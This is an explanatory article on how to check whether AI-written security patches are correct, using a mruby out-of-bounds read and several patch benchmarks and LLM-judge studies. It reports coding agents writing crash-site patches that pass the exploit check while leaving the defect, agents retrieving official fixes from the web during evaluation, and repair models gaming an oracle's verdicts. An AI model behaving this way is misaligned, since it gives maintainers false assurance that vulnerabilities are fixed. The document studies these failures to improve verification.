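# Language-model judges and static analyzers as oracles for patch correctness

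## Why a blocked exploit does not show that the cause is gone

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets an attacker make a program do something its developers never intended, such as leak the contents of memory or run the attacker's own code. Developers remove vulnerabilities with patches, which are changes to the source code. They usually exchange a patch as a diff, a list of the lines to delete and add. Language-model agents can now write patches from a bug report and a copy of the code, so someone must decide which patches to accept. An *oracle* is any procedure that returns a verdict on whether a patch is correct.

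The most convenient oracle is the exploit itself. People who report a vulnerability usually attach a *proof of concept* (PoC), an input or program that triggers it. A C or C++ program can read memory outside its own data and keep running normally, so testers compile it with a *sanitizer*, a set of compiler-inserted checks that stop the program and report errors such as out-of-bounds reads. The report includes a crash stack, the chain of function calls still in progress when the program stopped. To check a patch, the tester applies it, rebuilds the program and runs the PoC again, and the patch passes if the sanitizer reports nothing.

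That procedure is an *execution-based check*, an oracle that runs the patched program on tests, PoCs or inputs from a fuzzer (a tool that generates test inputs in bulk). A *plausible patch* passes the supplied tests, whether or not it is correct. A *root-cause fix* removes the defect that made the exploit possible, on every path that reaches it. An *overfitted patch* passes the available check but leaves the defect in place or breaks behaviour the developers intended.

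*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 213 repair tasks in C and C++, sets two conditions for a valid patch. Every input that triggered the sanitizer error in the vulnerable program must run without a sanitizer error in the patched one. Every input that the program accepts under a *reference patch*, a trusted fix for the same bug, must also run without a sanitizer error under the candidate patch and produce output equivalent to that of the reference. A PoC supplies only one input for the first condition and usually none for the second.

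### An out-of-bounds read in mruby

mruby is a small implementation of the Ruby programming language, made for embedding in other software. In April 2022 Wong (2022), in *Out-of-bounds Read in mrb_get_args*, reported that a single line of Ruby could crash it. The bug received the identifier CVE-2022-1276, and the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, NVD's *CVE-2022-1276 Detail*, lists arbitrary code execution as a possible consequence.

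mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the Ruby source into bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions, and a virtual machine then executes the bytecode. The two have to agree on where a function's arguments are. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler places each in its own register, a numbered slot that the virtual machine can read. From 15 upwards the compiler packs them all into one array and puts that array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the argument count to decide which layout it is dealing with, so a count of 15 means "look inside the array".

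The bug occurs in assignments of the form `s[i] = v`. Ruby treats these as method calls and passes the value on the right of the equals sign as an extra argument. Keyword arguments take up another slot, so a call with keywords reaches 15 with only 13 positional arguments, and the compiler has to start packing at 13. Shen and colleagues trace the mistake to the compiler function `gen_assignment`, which first sets the limit correctly, at 13 for calls with keywords and 14 for calls without. But for calls with keywords, the later condition that triggers packing compares the count with 14. With exactly 13 positional arguments, the comparison fails and the compiler leaves 15 unpacked values in the registers.

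Wong's PoC hits that number. It assigns into a string, with thirteen zeros between the square brackets, an empty set of keyword arguments after them and a further zero on the right-hand side. The crash then unfolds like this:

1. The compiler emits bytecode for a call with fifteen unpacked arguments.
2. The virtual machine runs the string's assignment method, `mrb_str_aset_m`, which calls `mrb_get_args` to collect the arguments.
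3. `mrb_get_args` finds a count of 15 and treats the first register as a pointer to an array.
4. The register holds an ordinary value, and following it as a pointer leads to memory that is not an array at all.

The sanitizer in Wong's run recorded a read at address 0x11, as one would expect if the program had used a small integer as a pointer.

The crash stack in the report begins with `mrb_get_args`, in the file class.c, followed by the string method and the virtual machine's main loop. The function with the wrong comparison is absent because it had returned before the virtual machine started, and a crash stack lists only calls still in progress. NVD's one-line description also names `mrb_get_args`. A person or tool that starts from the stack or the public record therefore starts where the program crashed.

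### Two patches for the same crash

The mruby developer changed the packing condition in the code generator, codegen.c, so that packing also happens at 13. The developer explained in the commit message (GitHub, *codegen.c*) that two more arguments, the keywords and the right-hand side, are still to come. The virtual machine now finds an array where the count indicates one. Its own code was correct, so the patch does not change it.

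Shen and colleagues compare this with a patch that an AI agent wrote for the same bug. The agent added a type check at the point of the crash and left the compiler unchanged. The virtual machine now unpacks the first register only if it holds an array. When the PoC runs again, the compiler still emits fifteen loose values and the count is still 15. But the first register holds an integer, so the new check fails and the virtual machine skips the read that used to crash. The sanitizer reports nothing, so the patch is plausible.

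The patch is also overfitted. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent guarded only one of them. The PoC assigns into a string, but a similar assignment into an array goes through an unguarded routine and still causes an out-of-bounds read. An attacker with the public PoC would have to change little more than the type of the object being assigned into.

The other failure involves no crash. It occurs when the first of the thirteen arguments is itself an array. The compiler again fails to pack the arguments and the count is again 15, but the type check now succeeds because the first register holds an array. The virtual machine unpacks that array as though it were the whole argument list and discards the other arguments, so the string method computes its answer from the wrong values. These inputs also went wrong before the patch, and the patch does not fix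 them because the defect occurs before the check. A sanitizer cannot catch this case because every memory access is legal.

An overfitted patch can also be too strict, stopping the crash but rejecting legitimate input. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. The vulnerable code used arithmetic on internal type numbers to decide whether to treat the endpoints as strings. It wrongly treated the endpoints in `range(9.9, [])` as strings and crashed. PHP's developers replaced the arithmetic with a direct test of the types. A more defensive patch adds a check just before the dangerous access and raises an error unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing regression tests. However, PHP deliberately allows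 `range(9.9, '0')`, converting the string to a number, and the defensive patch rejects that call. Only a test that the developers added with their fix exposes the difference.

Le and colleagues hold that a fix which blocks the PoC but breaks a small part of the feature is strictly worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. This is slightly overstated for the mruby patch, which does stop the only public exploit, but their worry about false assurance still applies. The PoC used to cause a crash that somebody could investigate. Now the same malformed call continues without crashing, and the project has closed the ticket.

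### How often agents patch the symptom

The mruby case comes from a larger experiment. Shen and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on the 300 tasks of the SEC-bench benchmark, which accepts a patch when the original PoC no longer crashes. In all, 81% of the resulting patches modified a function on the crash stack. Even in the 92 tasks where the developers had made their own fix somewhere off the stack, 64% of the agent's patches edited a crash-stack function and passed the PoC.

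A patch's location alone does not show that the patch is wrong. Some bugs are in the code where the program crashes, and a fix can be correct even if the developer chose a different place. The paper's benchmark gives firmer evidence because it tests patches on many more inputs. Averaged over eleven agents, 83.1% of patches blocked the original PoC, but only 45.3% met the full standard. Of the 81 Codex patches that blocked the PoC and then failed, 41 were incomplete local checks like the one in mruby, as were 47 of 87 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one task from rdkit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged a buffer immediately before the line that overflowed it, but with other inputs the same bad values got past that line and into different arrays.

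The remaining failures took other forms. In assimp, a library for loading 3D models, a loop skipped an invalid face without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces the function returned. Another agent, Buttercup, patched an overflow in nDPI, a network-traffic analyser, by deleting the whole block that extracted metadata from encrypted connections. Less often, an agent added a check so broad that it rejected valid input.

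These proportions would probably be lower on an ordinary sample of bugs, because the benchmark includes only vulnerabilities whose fix lies off the crash stack. They were chosen because a guard at the crash site is tempting but wrong in those cases. The prompt included an instruction to target the underlying root cause, but its commands for verifying a fix only compiled the program and ran the PoC. An agent could therefore follow every verification step and still finish with a patch like the one for mruby.

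### Oracles that do not run the exploit

Running the patched program on more inputs helps, but Shen and colleagues concede that the fuzzing in their own method cannot guarantee coverage of every relevant path. The alternative is to examine the patch without running the exploit, and three kinds of oracle do this.

A *language-model judge* is a language model prompted to give a verdict on a patch. It works from the diff and whatever else is in the prompt. If the prompt contains only the agent's change to mruby, it includes a sensible-looking type check but none of the faulty comparison. A *static analyzer* looks for defects in source code without running it and issues an alert for each one. It relies on its own model of how values move through the code. In mruby, the bad argument count passes from the compiler to the virtual machine inside generated bytecode, and a model built from C variables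 and function calls may well not include that route. A *patch classifier* is a model trained to predict whether a patch is correct from the diff and the surrounding code. It applies patterns learned from earlier patches, and a type check before a memory access appears in both real fixes and overfitted patches.

The developer's correct patch changes a comparison between small integers in a file that does not appear on the crash stack. It contains no bounds check or type check and has no visible connection to memory safety. The agent's incorrect patch looks more like a security fix, so an oracle that judges by appearance could accept it and reject the developer's.

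These oracles are still attractive because they don't depend on somebody having found the right input. A competent reviewer who opened codegen.c and counted the arguments would see that the packing condition was wrong without constructing the array assignment that still causes a crash. Among earlier methods for validating patches, Shen and colleagues list static analysis and language-model judging, the latter in Atlantis, Team Atlanta's entry in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automated vulnerability repair.

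Can a language-model judge, a static analyzer or a patch classifier tell the two mruby patches apart, and do the same for many other bugs? The most important measure is the *false-acceptance rate*, the share of incorrect patches that an oracle accepts as correct. However, an oracle that rejected every patch would have a perfect false-acceptance rate and still be useless.

The other question is whether an oracle that can tell good patches from bad ones can still do so after a *repair model*, the model that writes the patches, has trained on its verdicts. Le and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on the agent runs that passed a benchmark, so each wrongly accepted patch trains the model to write more like it. The same holds when an oracle's verdict is used directly as the repair model's reward. Training then favours whatever the oracle accepts, which may include ways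 to raise the score without making the patch more correct, known as *gaming* or reward hacking. Even if an oracle reliably separates the two mruby patches when the agent that wrote the bad one had never trained against it, it might not do so after a repair model has trained on its verdicts.

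## Building reference labels to test an oracle against

To measure an oracle, a tester needs patches with trusted labels that mark each one correct or incorrect. The tester runs the oracle on every patch and compares its verdicts with the labels to calculate the false-acceptance rate.

Labels contain mistakes too, and those mistakes count against the oracle. Suppose 7% of the patches labelled correct actually leave the defect in place, and 10% of those labelled incorrect are actually sound. An oracle that is never wrong would then have a measured false-rejection rate of 7% and a false-acceptance rate of 10%. An oracle with a false-acceptance rate of 3% on the same labels would look better, but it would have wrongly rejected at least seven of every ten sound patches labelled incorrect.

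Labels can come from running the patched program on more inputs, from tests that developers wrote for their own fix, or from experts who read the patch.

### More inputs and a trusted fix

PatchBench, the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, labels a patch by running it. For each of the 213 tasks, two fuzzers each run for ten minutes on the vulnerable program. A directed fuzzer starts from the PoC, follows its path through the program and then branches off, which keeps the new inputs close to the defect. An ordinary fuzzer explores the program broadly. The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug and the ordinary one found 4, so ordinary fuzzing alone is a weak test of whether a patch covers close variants of the PoC.

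Shen and colleagues then run every input on the vulnerable program and on a build with the reference patch. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program form a crashing set, and inputs that crash neither build form a benign set. A candidate patch solves the task if it meets four requirements:

1. No input in the crashing set triggers a sanitizer error.
2. No input in the benign set triggers one either.
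3. On benign inputs, the program's output matches that of the reference build. Depending on the project, the output may be decoded values, generated files or the return value of a library call. Inputs whose output varies between three runs of the reference build do not count.
4. Every unit test (a small test of one function or feature) that passes on the reference build also passes on the candidate.

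The table gives results for five of the eleven agents, as percentages of all tasks. OpenHands is an open-source framework that can run different models as coding agents.

| Agent and model | Blocks the PoC | Blocks the whole crashing set | Meets requirements 2 to 4 | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
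| Atlantis, both models | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |

Scoring by the PoC alone inflates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average across all eleven agents. It also ranks agents in the wrong order. OpenHands blocks far more PoCs with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solves slightly fewer tasks.

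Most of the behavioural failures come from the output comparison, which 75.5% of patches pass on average, and the unit tests, which 79.9% pass. Few patches introduce a new sanitizer error on benign inputs. Without the output comparison, the average solve rate would rise by 8.1 percentage points. To check whether those rejections were fair, Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that none had fixed the vulnerability.

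The method also accepts some bad patches. In a manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches and 6.8% of the Atlantis patches that met every requirement still left the root cause partly unfixed, because the fuzzers had not produced an input that exposed the problem. On inputs in the crashing set, a patched program only has to avoid a sanitizer error. It may reject the input or process it, and the method does not compare the result with the reference. A patch that gives a wrong answer on an input that used to crash can therefore pass unless a unit test covers that case.

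Fuzzing takes only twenty minutes per task, but the reference patch takes more effort, and Shen and colleagues examined it by hand for every task. The project also needs a working fuzzing setup and a test suite that still builds, and somebody must already have fixed the bug.

Meta released a similar benchmark, AutoPatchBench, in April 2025, with 136 C and C++ bugs. After ten minutes of fuzzing, a debugger compares the state of the patched program with the state of the developer's version. It finds the closest function in the call stack that leads to both changes, then compares arguments, return values and local variables just above that point.

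To check this method, security experts reviewed 44 patches that had survived the fuzzing, all written by the model Llama 4 Maverick, and judged only 5 correct. The state comparison accepted all 5 and rejected 32 of the 39 incorrect ones, a false-acceptance rate of 18%. But because so few patches were correct to begin with, 7 of the 12 that it would label correct were wrong. The method was lenient partly by design. It counted the two versions as equivalent if both timed out, and for some bugs the PoC never reached the code that the developer had changed, so there was nothing to compare.

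### Tests that developers wrote for the fix

When developers fix a bug, they often add a test for it in the same commit. Le and colleagues call this a developer's test and use it to label patches from other authors. Such a test is easy to obtain and can specify the program's correct behavior on an input that used to crash it, or on a similar input. For example, the test for PHP's `range()` function requires `range(9.9, '0')` to return the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. One defensive patch raises an error on this call instead, so it fails the test.

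Le and colleagues collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, all with such tests. They first build the patched program and run each PoC ten times, since some bugs crash only occasionally. The project's existing tests come next, and the developer's test last. They applied this procedure to patches from three Claude models, all running in the same open-source agent:

| Model | Passes the PoC | Passes existing tests | Passes the developer's test | Share of PoC-passing patches that fail the developer's test |
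|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing tests hardly distinguish the models. The newest model writes better patches, but about a third of its patches that block the PoC still fail the developer's test.

In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a larger scale, to 209 bugs from 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times per bug. Of the 2,952 patches that passed the PoC and the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. The failure rate ranged from 32.3% to 49.8% across the six combinations of tool and model. Both models are older, so current agents may well do better.

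These two studies share two authors and the PHP example, so they are not fully independent evidence. But PatchBench comes from a different group and uses a different method, and 39% of the Codex patches that blocked its PoCs were invalid. The bugs and models differ too much for the similar figures to mean much, but the PatchBench result makes it unlikely that the high failure rates are a quirk of developers' tests.

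Tests define correct behaviour more strictly in some projects than in others. A test for Exiv2, an image-metadata library, specifies the return value and the exact text of the output and the error message. One for CPython, the main implementation of Python, requires a `TypeError`. A patch that stops the crash but raises a different exception fails the CPython test, which is reasonable because Python programs catch exceptions by type. Rejecting a patch because its error message is worded differently is harder to justify, so someone should read a sample of the failures before treating them all as incorrect patches.

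Yu and colleagues compared the failing patches with the developers' versions. They attributed 680 of the 1,250 failures to violations of the program's specification, 515 to an incorrect root cause, and 55 to poor coding practice. The root-cause category means only that the patch edited a different function from the developer's, which is weaker evidence than the name suggests.

Their review of the 1,702 patches that passed is more useful for judging the labels. They considered 1,266 (74.4%) equivalent to the developer's patch, 56 correct but slower, and 208 correct but less clearly so. The other 172 (10.1%) were wrong despite passing every test. Some of these allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that an out-of-bounds access landed on valid memory. Others removed an assertion, a statement that stops the program when a condition that should always hold is false. This prevented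 the crash without fixing the condition.

Evaluation with developers' tests can also reject a correct patch because of an edit conflict. In Fiber, a web framework written in Go, an agent fixed the root cause of a bug and updated a test file to cover the fix. The developers had changed the same file, so the evaluation script hit a conflict when it tried to apply their version on top of the agent's, and it recorded a failure. Le and colleagues report that such conflicts can affect up to about 32% of cases in a full run. They fix this by restoring the affected test files to their original state before adding the developers' test.

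The biggest restriction is that only some bugs can have such labels. Both studies excluded bugs whose fix came without a suitable test, so their samples probably favour well-maintained projects.

### Expert assessment

Experts can recognise a defect that no available input triggers. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) used expert judgement to compare Codex with their own repair agent, Kumushi. Both agents ran on GPT-5.2 and attempted the same 178 C and C++ bugs.

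The first of their two assessment tiers is automatic. A patch must compile, block the PoC, pass the project's tests and block every crashing variant found in 12 hours of fuzzing. This leaves 153 patches from Codex and 152 from Kumushi, so the first tier cannot separate the two agents. Wang and colleagues call the patches that pass this tier "plausible", a stricter use of the word than passing the supplied tests.

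In the second tier, human raters read the surviving patches and label each one a root-cause fix or a symptom fix. A root-cause fix "directly repairs the underlying defect" at its source. A symptom fix prevents or reduces the crash without addressing the defect, and may leave related paths open. Raters also note whether the patch contains unrelated edits.

The eight raters were graduate students who had done research in software security, including more than a year on vulnerabilities. Three of them independently assessed each bug, reproducing the crash and working out its cause before labelling the patches. They did not know which agent had written each patch, and the majority decided the label.

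The raters judged 129 of Kumushi's 152 patches (84.9%) to be root-cause fixes, against 119 of Codex's 153 (77.8%), a difference that is not statistically significant. For the 144 bugs where both agents had a surviving patch, the raters also chose the better of the two. They preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with 37 ties, a significant difference (p = 0.0065). A patch that lost this comparison may still have fixed the root cause, because when both patches did, the raters could prefer the more precise one or the one with fewer unrelated edits.

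For building labels, the more important number is the 57 symptom fixes among the 305 surviving patches. Twelve hours of fuzzing per bug had not exposed a problem in any of those 57.

In libsndfile, a library for reading and writing audio files, a decoder assumes that each block of compressed audio divides evenly into groups of samples. If a malformed file declares a block size that doesn't, the decoder writes past the end of a buffer. Codex added bounds checks inside the decoding loop, which counts as a symptom fix, while Kumushi's root-cause fix made the library reject the impossible block size when it reads the file header. The label depends on where the patch intervenes, so a rater can call a patch a symptom fix without finding an input that still breaks it.

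On average, two of the three raters gave the same label, root cause or symptom, to 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. If abstentions were rare, those averages imply that the raters split two to one on roughly 28% of Codex's patches and 21% of Kumushi's.

Wang and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

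A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The raters scored 0.57 on Codex's patches and 0.62 on Kumushi's. Wang and colleagues attribute these moderate values to the high proportion of root-cause fixes. If raters used that label 75% of the time at random, two of them would agree on 62.5% of patches (0.75² + 0.25²), which leaves little room for agreement above chance. This is a fair explanation of the values, but the raters still disagreed on some patches. When an oracle disagrees with a rater on one of those patches, it is not clear that the oracle is wrong.

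Expert review is also the slowest way to get labels. Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes about 16 minutes per patch. If three raters each spend that long on every patch, 305 patches take more than 240 hours of work.

Experts in different studies may also apply different standards to the same patch. Yu and colleagues describe a PHP bug in which the code for listing a class's variables mishandled virtual properties, which have no stored value, and read outside an array. The developers made the code skip virtual properties. A repair tool instead added bounds checks before the array accesses, which Yu and colleagues counted as functionally correct but suboptimal. Wang and colleagues would probably classify such a check as a symptom fix under their definitions. A tester has to choose one standard before collecting labels, because an oracle that follows one will seem to make mistakes under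 the other.

### Wrong references and valid alternatives

Reference patches usually come from developers, who sometimes get the fix wrong. Shen and colleagues found an example in ARVO, the dataset of reproducible C and C++ vulnerabilities from which both they and Meta took their bugs. ARVO lists a commit in the graphics library skia as the fix for a buffer overflow. The commit deletes a macro, which changes the width of a data type that the fuzzer uses to interpret its input. The PoC's bytes then decode to a different test case, so the crash disappears but the overflow remains. The commit passed the usual check for such datasets, that the PoC crashes the program before the fix and not after it.

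A bad reference patch can cause many wrong labels. PatchBench's crashing set contains only inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the reference build. If the reference patch is incomplete, the inputs that would reveal the gap crash both builds and end up in neither set, so every candidate with the same gap passes. Running the fuzzer for longer wouldn't help, because any new inputs of this kind would be excluded too.

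This is why Shen and colleagues inspected each reference patch. They discarded tasks where the patch did not address the root cause. More often the patch was sound but included unrelated changes, which they removed. Wang and colleagues let their raters consult the developer's patch but not treat it as the truth, because they considered such patches often incomplete. Neither study measures how often developers' patches fail, so a tester who skips the inspection cannot estimate how many labels are wrong.

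The opposite problem is that one bug can have several correct fixes. In a CPython example from Yu and colleagues, the program allocated an object with many fields and sometimes hit an error before filling them all. The cleanup code then tried to release fields that still contained garbage. The developers recorded how many fields the program had filled, so the cleanup code would release only those. A repair tool instead set every field to an empty value at the start. Both fixes work and return the same error to the caller, but the partly built object differs in memory.

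Shen and colleagues object to Meta's state comparison because two programs can behave identically while their internal states differ. Meta found no correct patches rejected for this reason, but it checked only five. A method that rejects a quarter of correct patches would still accept all five about 24% of the time.

Comparing only the final output, as PatchBench does, avoids many of these false rejections, but probably not all. The benign set can include malformed inputs that crash neither build, and two sound fixes might handle such an input differently. The 18 rejected Codex patches that turned out to be wrong are good evidence that this is rare, though they come from one agent and one of the four requirements.

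Reading every patch takes too much work, but a tester can read a selection. The most informative patches are those that fail only a comparison with the reference, because any valid alternatives to the reference would be among them. Reading a random sample of the patches that pass every check also helps the tester estimate how many bad ones get through.

### Which patches to include

Accurate labels are not enough if an oracle can guess them without judging the patch. Every fix in PatchBench lies outside the functions on the crash stack, while agents tend to edit functions on it, so an oracle could do well there by rejecting any patch that touches the stack. On ordinary bugs, this rule would reject many correct patches. An earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues found that about 60% of fixes change a function on the stack, so a test set needs both bugs that are fixed there and bugs that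 are fixed elsewhere.

A language-model judge may also approve a patch because it matches a fix in the judge's training data. Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches on SEC-bench resembled the developers' published fixes. For three agents, between 22.0% and 27.7% of the patches were near copies, probably because the models had been trained on the fixes. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, after which the share of near copies fell to 1.4% or less. A judge that can search the web or read the project's full version history could find a fix without having been trained on it. Le and colleagues watched a repair agent fetch the official fix for one bug from the web. For another bug, the agent searched the version history and found the fix for an earlier, related bug, which contained the same change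 as the official fix. A tester should therefore block the judge's access to the web and the full version history.

Each bug also needs both correct and incorrect patches. Yu and colleagues generated up to 30 patches per bug. For 31.1% of the bugs, every patch that passed the PoC and the existing tests also passed the developers' tests, and for another 28.2%, every such patch failed them. An oracle could judge all of these patches correctly just by recognising whether the bug is easy or hard. Only 34% of the bugs, about 71 of the 209, had both passing and failing patches, which require the oracle to tell a good patch from a bad one for the same bug. Testers should report results for these bugs separately, and should keep all patches for a given bug together when splitting the data into tuning and test sets.

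## Having a language model review the patch

A language-model judge needs only a prompt, with no build environment or training data. The prompt's contents greatly affect the verdicts. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a literature review of such judges in software engineering, defines the judge as a function. It takes the criteria, the item to evaluate and sometimes a reference solution, and returns a verdict, optionally with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Some judges compare two candidates or rank several, but accepting a patch requires a verdict on that patch alone, because even the best candidate may leave the defect in place. Only 5 of the 42 studies in the review used a judge on code patches, so there is less evidence for this use than for judging newly written code.

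### What the judge receives

The prompt normally contains the bug report and the patch as a diff. The tester can add a reference patch, a *rubric* (a written list of what a valid fix for one particular bug must do) or access to the rest of the code. In the mruby case, each choice would give the judge something different to work with:

- From the report and the diff alone, the judge learns about the crash and the new type check but nothing about the compiler.
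- A reference patch reveals that the developers changed a comparison in codegen.c. The judge then has to work out whether a type check in another file has the same effect.
- A rubric can state the condition directly: whenever the argument count is 15, the compiler must have packed the arguments into an array. The agent's patch clearly fails this.
- With access to the repository, the judge can trace the bad count back to the compiler itself, provided it decides to look.

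A reference patch helps only if it works. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of flaws that let users reach data or functions they have no right to, lists three vulnerabilities in the application Usememos whose official patches fail the PoC test. A judge prompted to look for equivalence with such a patch will approve copies of a fix that does not work.

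### Raters with their own rubrics disagree

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics at Google with human raters before trying them on a model. Three of the researchers rated 52 patches for five bugs that Google's sanitizers had reported. Every patch made the failing test pass. Each rater read the bug report and the developer's fix, wrote a rubric, and labelled all 52 patches valid or invalid.

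Fleiss's kappa for the three raters was 0.31, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.39. The raters disagreed about the root cause, whether unnecessary changes matter, and how much a fix should take into account besides function. Sometimes a rater had misread the code. Wang and colleagues' raters agreed more, at 0.57 to 0.62, without any rubric for individual bugs. Their question was narrower, whether a patch fixed the root cause or a symptom, but the bugs and patches were also different.

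Each of Google's raters then labelled the patches again with a colleague's rubric. A rater's two sets of labels agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. Two raters using the same rubric agreed more, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.84, so the labels depended more on the rubric than on the rater.

The three then wrote rubrics together from a common template and gave them to three engineers new to the study, who reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.66 on the same patches. The sample was small, at five bugs, but every comparison pointed in the same direction.

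The template has sections for the root cause, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. The published example concerns a C++ class member that no constructor initialised. It lists four requirements:

1. Initialise the member.
2. Use the particular value that means "not set".
3. Do this in the class definition, with an in-class initialiser.
4. Change the header file and do not work around the problem in the test.

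The third requirement is largely a matter of style, because a patch that set the right value in every constructor would fix the defect but still fail the rubric.

### Drafting and correcting a rubric

Writing a rubric by hand for every bug takes time, so Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the rubrics. The model filled in the template using the bug's description and the developer's fix. One developer corrected each draft and recorded the reasons, and a second developer checked the corrections.

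Of 50 draft rubrics, 44 needed edits. The median edit was 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. Developers deleted text from 39 rubrics and added text to only 3. In 31 rubrics, they removed constraints that a correct fix need not meet, such as minimal changes. In 10, they loosened requirements that only the developer's own solution could satisfy. Nine drafts contained factual errors, including wrong diagnoses of the root cause. A judge using a wrong diagnosis may approve the wrong kind of fix.

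Missing requirements are harder to notice than superfluous ones, and for a security patch they may do more harm. In the PHP example from Le and colleagues, a rubric that ruled out only the crash would accept the defensive patch. The rubric must also require that `range(9.9, '0')` still return a list of numbers. A tester should therefore include the developer's test in the drafting prompt along with the fix.

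Google's method assumes that a fix already exists, which is true for a benchmark but not for a new vulnerability. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent explore the repository and write the rubric from what it finds. They use the scores to choose among several patches for the same issue. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary bugs and feature requests in Python projects, selecting patches this way solved 54.2% of tasks with one open repair model and beat the strongest alternative by at least 3.5 percentage points. Without the exploration step, the criteria were vaguer and less specific to the code. Their main result is about choosing the best candidate, which is easier than deciding whether it is good enough to accept.

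### How Google's judge performed

To test the judge, Shi and colleagues took 50 sanitizer bugs from Google's internal code and had a repair agent write 20 patches for each. For each bug, they kept up to three different patches that made the failing test pass. This left 115 patches for 48 bugs, nearly all in C++. Most of the patches addressed data races (two threads using the same memory without coordination) or reads of uninitialised memory. Buffer overflows do not appear as a category, so the sample differs from the memory-safety bugs in PatchBench.

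Three raters labelled each patch independently with the corrected rubric. They agreed unanimously on 81 patches and settled the other 34 by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each patch from the bug's description, the diff and the same rubric. It returned its reasoning, a label and a short justification. The published precision and recall determine the full table of results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
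|---|---|---|---|
| Raters say valid | 41 | 3 | 44 |
| Raters say invalid | 22 | 49 | 71 |
| Total | 63 | 52 | 115 |

The judge accepted 22 of 71 invalid patches, a false-acceptance rate of 31%. With so few patches, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 21% to 43%. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the raters was 0.57.

Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other prompts. One contained the draft rubric before any human correction. Another contained a free-form rubric, which the model had written without the template and nobody had corrected. The third had no rubric and supplied the developer's fix as a reference patch. The counts again follow from the published figures:

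| Added to the prompt | Cohen's kappa | Valid patches accepted, of 44 | Invalid patches accepted, of 71 | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 41 | 22 | 31% |
| Draft rubric | 0.38 | 29 | 19 | 27% |
| Reference patch | 0.39 | 37 | 29 | 41% |
| Free-form rubric | 0.29 | 36 | 35 | 49% |

Correcting the drafts improved kappa a lot, but only because the judge rejected fewer valid patches. It accepted 12 more valid patches and 3 more invalid ones. Shi and colleagues also credit the corrections with raising precision, the share of accepted patches that are valid, from 0.60 to 0.65, but that gain came entirely from the extra valid patches. A tester who cares only about false acceptances would have done about as well with the uncorrected drafts, but would have lost a third of the valid patches.

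The template seems to have helped more with bad patches. Without it, the judge accepted half of them. Testers without a rubric usually use the reference patch, which led to a false-acceptance rate of 41%.

The comparison probably favours the corrected rubric, because the raters used that rubric to produce the labels. If the rubric contains a mistaken requirement, the raters and the judge will both apply it, and the mistake will count as agreement. A judge with the reference patch has to infer requirements that the raters could read. A fairer test would use labels from people who had never seen the rubric, although the low agreement in the first trial suggests that those labels would be noisy.

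Many of the judge's errors were on patches that the raters had also disagreed about. It accepted 14 of the 25 invalid patches on which the raters had at first disagreed (56%), but only 8 of the 46 that all three had called invalid (17%). Only two of the raters' 34 disagreements were about whether the code was functionally correct, and 15 arose because a rater had overlooked a requirement. The rest came from ambiguous rubrics or differing views on unnecessary changes.

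### Why a rejection is stronger evidence

Google's judge was right in 49 of its 52 rejections (94%) and 41 of its 63 acceptances (65%). These percentages depend on the proportion of invalid patches, which was 62% in this test. In the sample from Wang and colleagues, about 80% of the surviving patches were root-cause fixes. With that proportion of valid patches and the same error rates, about 92% of acceptances and 72% of rejections would be right.

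A rejection is still stronger evidence about a single patch than an acceptance. The judge rejected 69% of invalid patches and 7% of valid ones, so an invalid patch was about ten times as likely to be rejected as a valid one. It accepted 93% of valid patches and 31% of invalid ones, so a valid patch was only three times as likely to be accepted as an invalid one.

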